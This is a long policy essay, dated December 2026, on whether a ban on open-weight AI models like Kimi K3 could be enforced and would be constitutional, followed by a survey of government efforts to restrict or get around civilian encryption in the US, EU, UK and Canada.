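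The evidence for the first effect is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that buyers will break the law for hardware they badly want and that some employees evade office bans, but not what a company would do if it lost a legal open-weight model. Many would probably pay for a closed one, which the provider can monitor more closely than anyone can monitor a download. A better test would be to find out what Australian officials used after their government banned DeepSeek's products from its systems in February 2025.

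The risk of displacement seems greatest if a ban covers the companies that host the models. Ball, who does not want to promote Chinese models, warned against scaring big American cloud companies away from hosting them, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". A start-up that now runs K3 through one of those companies might send the same customer data to an unknown host abroad to save money.

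Gomes has firmer evidence that poorer countries depend on others for AI. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A ministry in a country with none of these chips cannot train its own model, but it can download a small one, adapt it to a local language and run it on an ordinary server. Without open weights, it would have to rent a foreign service. Gomes acknowledges that such services are getting much cheaper. The ministry's data would still go abroad, however, and the provider could still cut off its access.

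How much a ban would add to this dependence depends on who imposed it. If the United States stopped its own companies from using Kimi, the ministry would lose nothing. If it stopped American companies from publishing weights, the ministry would still have Chinese models, and China would gain influence. Xi Jinping was already courting such countries the day after K3's launch, when he offered 5,000 AI training places to the developing world (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). If China also stopped publishing weights, the ministry would have only the models it already had and whatever foreign companies were willing to sell it.

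## Could a ban on open-weight models be enforced, and would it be lawful?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download them in about 31 hours. Running the model is much harder, because it needs 64 or more specialised chips. The police could never be sure of finding every copy of K3, but few people who had one could use it at home. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, so a ban on using it would be nearly as hard to enforce as a ban on having it.

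If 10,000 people download a model before a legislature bans it, and 99.9% of them delete it, ten copies remain, and any of the ten owners can share the file again. A ban meant to keep the model from terrorists would have failed, but one meant to stop American companies from building products on it may have worked very well, because a company with auditors and government customers has a lot to lose by breaking the law.

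### Where a government could act

A government can put pressure on the developer, the website that hosts the model file, the cloud company that runs the model or the business that uses it, or it can restrict the supply of chips. The table shows what an American ban could achieve at each of these points.

| Point of control | American publisher | Foreign publisher | Private person with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
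| Developer | Prevents the release | Little direct power | No effect |
| Hosting site | Removes the easiest source | Removes copies from American sites | No effect |
| Cloud provider | Stops most use of large models | Stops most American use of large models | Leaves own chips or a foreign host |
| Business user | Stops most open commercial use | Stops most open commercial use | Little effect |
| Chips | Could limit later models | Slows later models | No effect on chips already sold |

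Only the developer can keep a model's weights from everyone, and only until they are first uploaded. Even a limited release may let the weights spread. In 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put it on a public file-sharing network.

New Jersey's campaign against files for 3D-printed guns shows that legal pressure can lead a known publisher to restrict access. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, recounts that the state threatened Defense Distributed, a Texas company, with legal action in July 2018. The company took its files offline and began mailing them to customers on USB drives. That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it turns away people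 in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, along with everyone outside the United States.

The state largely got what it wanted from the company it had threatened, but a customer in Ohio can still forward the files to a friend in Newark. Also, if an AI developer screened its downloaders in this way, its model would no longer be open-weight, because the developer would be deciding who could have the file.

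Removing a model from Hugging Face, an American company, would cut off the source that most people use, but foreign sites could keep hosting it. For large models, the cloud companies matter more. They could easily stop selling access to K3, but they would have to inspect a customer's files to discover that the customer had copied K3 onto rented machines. The customer could also rent machines abroad. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, renting 64 of them for a weekend would cost about $9,200, which a criminal gang could afford.

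Business users are easier to supervise. A government can require contractors to declare which models they use and penalise false declarations, although a company that buys software may not know which model it contains. Chip controls work more slowly. They can delay the training of K3's successor, but they don't affect a model file that already exists or the chips in American data centres.

Several writers would therefore focus on the companies that deploy models. Stout wants policymakers to abandon export controls that miss their aims and to recognise the strong position of firms that provide access to models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on the blog dri.es, proposes aiming each rule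 at whoever controls the relevant decision, and blocking a release only where product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

That is sensible for most uses of AI, because a bank that lets a model reject loan applications can be held responsible for the decisions. It offers little protection against someone who runs an altered model at home, where no company supervises its use. If such a person could use the model to make a pathogen, the government has to act before the model is released or rely on other defences, such as controls on laboratory materials.

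### Export law and published software

Export controls are the main tool the US government already has. Cremean (2026) defines them as federal regulations on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover much software but generally exclude anything already public.

The exclusion is in *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Unclassified software falls outside the rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Someone in Chicago can therefore send OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, to a colleague in Shanghai without asking the Commerce Department for permission. The exclusion might not cover a model whose licence forbids users to pass the weights on.

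The exclusion has limits. An unreleased model is not yet public, so Commerce could try to stop its publication with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic about Fable and Mythos. Handing over weights would also be a much clearer export than answering a foreigner's questions, and the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable says access to weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce can also rewrite the exclusion, because it is a regulation and not a statute. It has already done so for some gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer, which stay under export control even after someone posts them online. Commerce could make a similar exception for model weights, subject to the First Amendment.

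A rule that restricted only foreigners' access to model weights would still amount to a ban on open publication. An article in Just Security explains that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. The article adds that the rule would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### The rule that exempted open weights

The Biden administration wrote an export control for model weights in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any user in any country. The bureau feared theft and diversion to hostile governments, and it wanted American companies to store such weights abroad only under strict security. It combined this control with wider controls on chips. Companies based in the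 United States and 18 close allies, including the United Kingdom, could hold the weights in those countries without an individual licence if they met security conditions.

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that weights freely available to the public were exempt.

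A company would normally have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a customer in Brazil, but the exemption would have let it publish an equally capable model to the whole world without one. This matched the general treatment of published software. But it also meant that a company could have avoided the licence by publishing its model's weights and giving up all control of them, and anyone could then have obtained them without stealing them.

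Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled innovation.

### What blacklisting a Chinese developer would do

Export controls on American software don't cover downloading a Chinese model, which is an import. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans send to the company, including chips and unpublished technology, but an American host could still run Moonshot's K3 on its own machines. The host could probably also publish improvements to it for everyone, including Moonshot.

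The government has also hesitated to use the Entity List. According to Particle News' *US Pauses Publication of Entity List That Would Blacklist DeepSeek*, the Commerce Department had held back more than 100 additions that other agencies had already approved, including DeepSeek, to limit escalation with Beijing.

Listing might hurt a Chinese developer indirectly. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a business strategy of giving away the weights and selling products and services around them. A measure that deterred paying customers would threaten that income and therefore the development of the next model, but the current model would still be free to download.

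### Informational materials

Treasury sanctions, the stronger measure that officials threatened over K3, usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the law's Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds.

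A downloadable model resembles these in that it is a file that crosses borders at no cost and people use it to get information. But a film does not write software or operate a computer, and a judge could decide that weights are closer to a machine than to a publication. The exemption is also limited to works that already exist, so an American company might be free to download K3 as published but still break sanctions by paying Moonshot to develop a custom version.

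The U.S. government itself sometimes relies on the exemption. *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cites it as one reason to doubt that sanctions restricted the plaintiffs' activities at all. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable, argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, but dropped its case before any ruling.

The closest precedent is TikTok. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the Berman Amendment when they stopped the first Trump administration from using IEEPA to ban the app. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A president who tried to ban downloads of K3 under IEEPA could also lose because of the Berman Amendment. That amendment would not block a new statute such as Hawley's import ban, though the First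 Amendment might.

A ban on K3 would be harder for the government to defend than the TikTok law. The Supreme Court accepted the government's concern that China could use TikTok to collect data on tens of millions of Americans, but that concern hardly applies to a model people run themselves.

### Three cases about code

The free-speech argument starts from "code is speech", a slogan that came from lawsuits over encryption software. Those lawsuits depended partly on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, which computers run.

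Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code and a paper about it. A district court held that the First Amendment protected both, and suggested that object code was speech too. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court also ruled for him, on narrower grounds. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and took no position on object code.

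The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department settled and let Bernstein publish. The 1999 opinion is the best-known precedent for publishing code and has influenced other courts, but no court has to follow it. That includes courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit and is where American publishers of AI models are most likely to need the precedent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters there.

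*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. The court told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict speech no more than necessary to serve that interest. It did not decide whether the export rules passed this test. The ruling still applies in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee.

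In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that bypassed the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer communicates with another. But it upheld the restriction on posting the program because the law targeted its ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea it expressed. The ruling remains binding on federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The program had already spread widely online by the time of the decision, and the film studios' victory did not remove it.

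The three cases did not establish a right to publish software, though people often cite them as if they had. Corley's is the only one in which an appeals court reached a lasting decision on the restriction itself, and he lost.

### The gun-file ruling of 2026

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, gave code less protection than the Sixth Circuit had. Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment covered all its gun files. Judge Krause, writing for the court, held that it covers some code but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, because a written score cannot perform a practical task by itself. She noted that a right to publish all code would also protect people who distribute ransomware.

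A publisher in the Third Circuit must now show that its code expresses something. The relevant facts include the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, what it communicates, and who is communicating with whom. Defense Distributed had not supplied these facts, so the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files were speech.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads the decision as improving technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. That reading is fair if the alternative is a rule that code is never speech, but the decision makes the publisher's task harder than it was under *Junger*.

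The ruling remains in force because the court refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argued that the appeals courts now disagree. The filing was only a request (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). The justices directed New Jersey to respond in September (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), which shows some interest but does not mean they will hear the case.

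### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that publishing weights carries no general First Amendment protection. He was answering civil-society groups and academics who had warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers used mainly to instruct a machine. Even an expert who looked at them would learn almost nothing without running the model or analysing it by computer.

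Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech just because people learn a lot by studying them. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the lock speech. If every object people could learn from counted as speech, the First Amendment would cover almost all conduct.

This seems right for a company that publishes weights so that customers can run them. It is less convincing for the Allen Institute, which publishes OLMo for researchers to study. Under the Third Circuit's test, the institute could point to actual scientific communication that involves the weights. A judge might protect that release but not a similar file that a company published to promote its cloud service.

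Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The First Amendment would apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, although the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. A ban might also violate the rights of people who use models to write or to find information, just as a ban on a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. He replied in 2024 that most users relied on closed models and so did not need the weights. That reply is weaker if closed services refuse a lawful request, or if a hospital cannot send them its data.

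EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that those users' freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models, and that restricting these tools raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. It accepts that AI models raise new questions and that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. EFF was writing about the order against Anthropic, whose weights were never public, so its argument is mainly about using a model. Someone could agree with EFF that people have a right to use AI and also agree with Rozenshtein that publishing weights is not speech in itself.

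If a court did treat weights as speech, a narrow ban would be much easier to defend than a broad one. A ban on every open model would stop a university from sharing a small program for reading medical scans, and a government worried about biological weapons would struggle to justify that. A ban limited to models that had failed a test for that risk would avoid this problem, but a judge might still ask what it achieved if an equally dangerous Chinese model was already available for download.

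A licence raises a further problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them anyway. These protections would also make the system fairer to companies with safe models, which would otherwise depend on an official's goodwill. However, a short deadline may leave too little time to test a complicated model.

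No court has decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech, whether the Commerce Department may stop a developer from making weights public, or whether the Berman Amendment covers weights. A court can rule only when someone with a real stake sues. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked who outside the AI labs would have legal standing to do so. A publisher facing a ban clearly would, but a researcher who wanted weights not yet published would have a harder case.

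### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates open-weight models without banning them as a class. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Article 53 normally requires the developer to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but must meet the other two.

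To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with special conditions for very large companies, so Meta's Llama licence probably does not qualify. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the Act does not require the developer to publish the training code.

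The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which is also ControlAI's threshold for a training licence, but the developer can contest the presumption. Developers of such models, whether open or closed, must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

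The duty to reduce risks could cause the most trouble for open-weight models. The Act does not say that safeguards must survive retraining, but if the Commission interpreted it to require this, developers of the largest open models might be unable to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could remove the weights from official download pages but not from people's computers.

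These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Moonshot gets no transition period if it offers the model in the EU. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine would be harder if the developer had no office or assets in Europe.

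## How governments would restrict civilian encryption

The third proposal would restrict encryption that prevents the state from reading people's data. A government could ban encryption outright. Short of a ban, it could limit the strength of encryption, collect copies of the keys, make companies give it access to particular conversations, or require phones to check messages before encrypting them. None of the main measures in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada would ban encryption altogether, though British law lets the government make a company remove it from a particular service.

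### One message under six rules

When Anna sends Ben "Meet at six" with end-to-end encryption, only their two phones can read it. If the law banned all encryption, Anna's phone would send the message unencrypted, and every company that carried it could read it. Western governments do not propose such a ban, because it would make online banking and shopping unsafe. A narrower ban would cover only end-to-end encryption, so the app company could read the message on its server before passing it to Ben.

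A law could instead allow end-to-end encryption but only with weak ciphers, such as those with short keys. There are 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys, and a computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key, a common length today.

Under key escrow, the phones use strong keys, but an official agency can recover them. Anna's phone encrypts the message with a new key, encrypts a copy of that key so that only the agency can decrypt it, and sends both. Police who have recorded both take a warrant to the agency, which recovers the message key.

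With access on request, the company must be able to let the police into a conversation when they bring a warrant, but nobody keeps spare keys. For example, when Anna messages Ben, the company's server could list a police phone as one of Ben's. Anna's phone would then encrypt one copy of the message for Ben and another for the police. Key escrow and access on request are both forms of exceptional access.

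In client-side scanning, software on Anna's phone checks her message before the phone encrypts it. The simplest version calculates a short fingerprint of each photo, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known child abuse images. This version doesn't scan text, so "Meet at six" goes to Ben without being checked. If Anna sent a listed photo, the phone would block it or alert the company. Broader versions also look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. They might flag "Meet at six" if they classed Ben as a child.

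| Restriction | Who else could read "Meet at six" | Could police read messages from before the warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all encryption | Anyone along the route | Yes, if somebody kept a copy |
| Ban on end-to-end encryption | The company, and anyone who breaks into its server | Yes, if the company kept a copy |
| Weak ciphers | Anyone with a recording and a fast computer | Yes, if somebody recorded them |
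| Key escrow | The agency, the police, and anyone who steals the agency's key | Yes, if somebody recorded them |
| Access on request | The police, and anyone who takes over the company's access system | Usually not |
| Client-side scanning | Nobody, unless the software flags it | Only flagged messages, and the scan needs no warrant |

Governments that favour exceptional access often say they support strong encryption. They may support strong ciphers, but a message that a third party can unlock is no longer end-to-end encrypted. Client-side scanning is harder to classify because only Anna and Ben can decrypt the message, but software acting for somebody else has already examined it.

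*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes an Indian rule that requires large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message, without disclosing its content. China's counter-terrorism law requires internet companies to help the authorities with decryption.

### The conflict of the 1990s

Most of the arguments date from the 1990s, when ordinary people first got encryption that the American government could not easily break. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a form of key escrow for telephones. Each call would begin with a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with a number unique to the chip. Two federal agencies would each hold half of that number and release their halves to police who had a warrant.

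The receiving phone would not work unless the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed that the check had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then talk with the chip's full encryption without the government being able to use its copy of the key. The flaw let users escape the police, so it doesn't prove that escrow exposes users to criminals, as people sometimes claim. It does show that experts working for the government could make a serious mistake in a fairly simple escrow system. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

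In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that put strong encryption on home computers. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people around the world were using PGP.

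The export rules generally allowed companies to sell only weak encryption abroad, often with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 computers. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. American software companies complained that foreign customers would buy stronger products elsewhere, and publishers of encryption code challenged the rules in court. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single review.

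Weak keys still put customers at risk 15 years after the government stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### What encryption costs the police

The British government compares messages to houses, parcels and cars, which the police can search with a judge's approval. "The online world is no different," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). A warrant has never guaranteed that the police will find anything readable, since people can burn letters. But a locked phone or an encrypted chat may hold a complete record of a crime that the police cannot read even with a warrant.

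The shooting at the Pensacola naval air station in Florida is one of the better examples of encryption hindering an investigation. In December 2019, a Saudi officer training there killed three American sailors. The FBI needed more than four months to get into his two iPhones, and then found that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen for years. Any accomplices would have had those months to flee or attack again. The FBI eventually got in without Apple's help, so the case is evidence of a dangerous delay rather than a permanent block.

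Totals of locked devices are less reliable than single cases. The FBI said it could not open 7,775 devices in the 2017 financial year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a large number, but some of those investigations will have succeeded through witnesses, phone records or copies of the same data held elsewhere, and the total does not separate them from the ones that failed.

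Police investigating child sexual abuse depend heavily on companies that scan their own services. Companies' reports lead to up to 80% of criminal investigations in this field, according to a statement in EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern when the EU's legal basis for such scanning was about to lapse in March 2026.

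A company that introduces end-to-end encryption can no longer scan messages on its servers, so it reports less child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports, received about 36 million in 2023 and counted about 29 million incidents in 2024. It attributed much of the decline to Meta's move to end-to-end encryption. This is strong evidence that encryption hides abuse from the companies, but weaker evidence that prosecutions are lost, because many reports concern the same widely shared images and many give the police too little information to act on.

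Police can also hack phones instead of attacking the encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organised criminals, and read its users' messages. By mid-2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. But this method relies on security flaws that leave innocent users exposed until someone fixes them, and it is too expensive for most ordinary investigations.

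### The case against access for some

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other cryptographers and computer scientists, is the best-known argument that giving the police access creates a weakness for everyone. Modern messaging apps keep changing their keys and deleting the old ones, so a thief who gets today's key cannot unlock messages recorded last month. Part of the paper's argument is that an escrow system weakens this protection because it has to keep the old keys.

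Exceptional access also adds complicated code to software that is already hard to secure, and the police may want some of it kept secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Whoever holds the keys to millions of conversations is a far more valuable target than any single phone. A company that opens messages for the US government will have trouble refusing the Indian or Turkish government, and the risk grows with each government that gets access. Suppose 50 governments each have their own means of access, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of it in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

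Attackers have already misused systems built for the police or stolen data from them. In 2004 and 2005 intruders in Vodafone's Greek network used its wiretapping functions to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several US phone companies and copied information that the police had requested under court orders. The US cybersecurity agency then advised officials who were likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. These cases involved telephone wiretaps rather than escrowed keys, so they do not prove that every access system would fail, but they do show that foreign spies target systems built for police access.

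An exceptional access key would be exposed to misuse more often than the secret keys companies already guard. Supporters of exceptional access can reply that those keys are just as dangerous. Someone who stole the keys Apple uses to sign software updates might be able to put spyware on a great many phones, and if Apple can protect those keys, perhaps it can protect one more. But a company needs its signing keys only when it releases software. It would need an access key every day, for requests from thousands of police forces, and any of those requests could come from a forger or a bribed official.

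In 2018, Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed a design that would reduce this danger for seized phones. Each phone would store its passcode in a form that only the manufacturer could decrypt. The police would need to have the phone, and unlocking it would permanently freeze it, so nobody could use the method secretly or on huge numbers of people at once. However, the manufacturer's key would still be worth stealing, and the design would not give police access to messages in transit.

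### The ghost user

The British proposal deals with messages in transit. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical officials at the intelligence agency GCHQ, published an essay on the website Lawfare. They pointed out that a messaging company's server already sends each phone the list of participants in a conversation, so the company could secretly add the police as an extra participant, which critics called a ghost user. This would not weaken the cipher or require anyone to store spare keys, and the police would see only the conversations named in a warrant. As Martin recounts, Levy and Robinson also expected the details of any access scheme to become public, and did not think that criminals would move to another service.

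This avoids the largest problem with escrow, a store of keys that a thief could take. But Anna's app would have to hide the new participant from her, so the company would have to change the software on every customer's phone to read a few customers' messages. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp joined civil-liberties groups in a 2019 letter opposing the idea. They argued that users could no longer trust an app to tell them who they were talking to, and that attackers or repressive governments could use the same function.

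The proposal has also become harder to carry out because several apps now let Anna and Ben compare codes or check a public log of keys, and either method could expose a ghost. A government that wanted ghosts would have to make companies weaken those checks. A court can limit whose conversations the police enter, but it cannot ensure that only the police use the function. Nobody has a good figure for how often ghosts would help the police catch someone they could not catch in another way, so it is hard to judge whether the gain is worth that risk.

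*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* cites a 2021 paper in which security researchers called client-side scanning, in practice, bulk interception spread across every device. It also cites the opposite view from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, which said in November 2025 that matching known images was effective and protected privacy. In 2021, Apple announced a scanner that would alert its staff only after about 30 matches in one account. Within weeks, researchers had made harmless images that produced the same hash as others. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The threshold would have protected most people from accidental matches, but it could not have stopped a government from demanding that Apple add other pictures to the list of images the scanner looked for.

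### The position in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Would it ban encryption? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2026/1881 | In force until 3 April 2028 | No, and it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages |
| Permanent EU law | Talks failed on 8 December | No, but one proposal might have allowed scanning before encryption |
| British capability notices | In force | Not in general, but a notice can end it for one service |
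| British Online Safety Act | In force | No, but it could require scanning |
| US STOP CSAM Act | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2025 | No, but it could deter companies |
| Canada's Bill C-2 | Introduced in June 2025 | No, but it could require access systems |

### The European Union

Campaigners call both European measures "Chat Control". The first, Regulation 2026/1881, is temporary and already law. It allows messaging companies to voluntarily scan what people send for child sexual abuse, which EU privacy rules would normally forbid. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as the companies that do so.

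The exception in the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) leaves out every message to which "end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover a message that Anna's phone is about to encrypt, so a company cannot rely on the exception for client-side scanning. According to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*, the Parliament added the exclusion on 9 July. The previous exception had expired on 3 April, which left companies without this legal basis for more than three months.

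The second measure is the permanent law that the European Commission proposed in May 2022. The original text included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted content, which the Parliament and later the member states rejected (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude such content. France's representative described this as a concession to the Parliament, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that netzpolitik published.

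The remaining dispute was mostly about unencrypted messages. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between letting companies scan all users' messages and requiring them to scan those of suspects. The Parliament wanted searches limited to particular users and known images, with a judge's approval. According to the November cable, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search everyone's messages for known images, new images and grooming.

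New images and grooming are much harder to detect than known images, because the software has to classify their content. If a service carried 10 billion messages a day and its software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent messages every day. Under the temporary rules, a person must confirm such a finding before the company reports it, so employees would have to review all of those messages.

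At the last moment, Reuter reports, the Irish government, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would not have required apps such as Signal to scan anything, but it might have given companies a legal basis for checking messages on their customers' phones. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against the governments' plans.

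The session on 8 December ended without a deal. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal*, blames the governments, which he says insisted on permanently allowing the scanning of chats between people not suspected of any crime. They also rejected an offer to adopt the uncontroversial parts of the law and leave the temporary exception unchanged until 2028. *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*, by Belgium's German-language broadcaster BRF, confirms that this seventh round failed and that the temporary rules still don't cover encrypted messages.

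### The British order to Apple

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary send a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep or build the ability to help investigators. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act, a company may have to remove electronic protection that it, or somebody acting for it, has applied. A notice can bind companies outside the country. A Judicial Commissioner, who reviews surveillance decisions, can refuse to approve a notice.

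The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. Normally Apple holds the keys to customers' backups and photos and can open them if a court orders it to. With the setting on, only the customer's devices hold those keys. In February 2025, soon after The Washington Post reported the notice, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the United Kingdom. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), also by the anoni.net community, adds that existing British users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, although Apple had not set a deadline by late November.

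The government has in practice ended end-to-end encryption for most of what Apple stores for its British customers. Those customers can still send end-to-end encrypted messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, and an Apple customer in Paris can still turn on end-to-end encryption for stored data. The first notice reportedly covered users everywhere. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the government had withdrawn that notice and issued another covering only "British users". Privacy International, which is suing the government, points out that this could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

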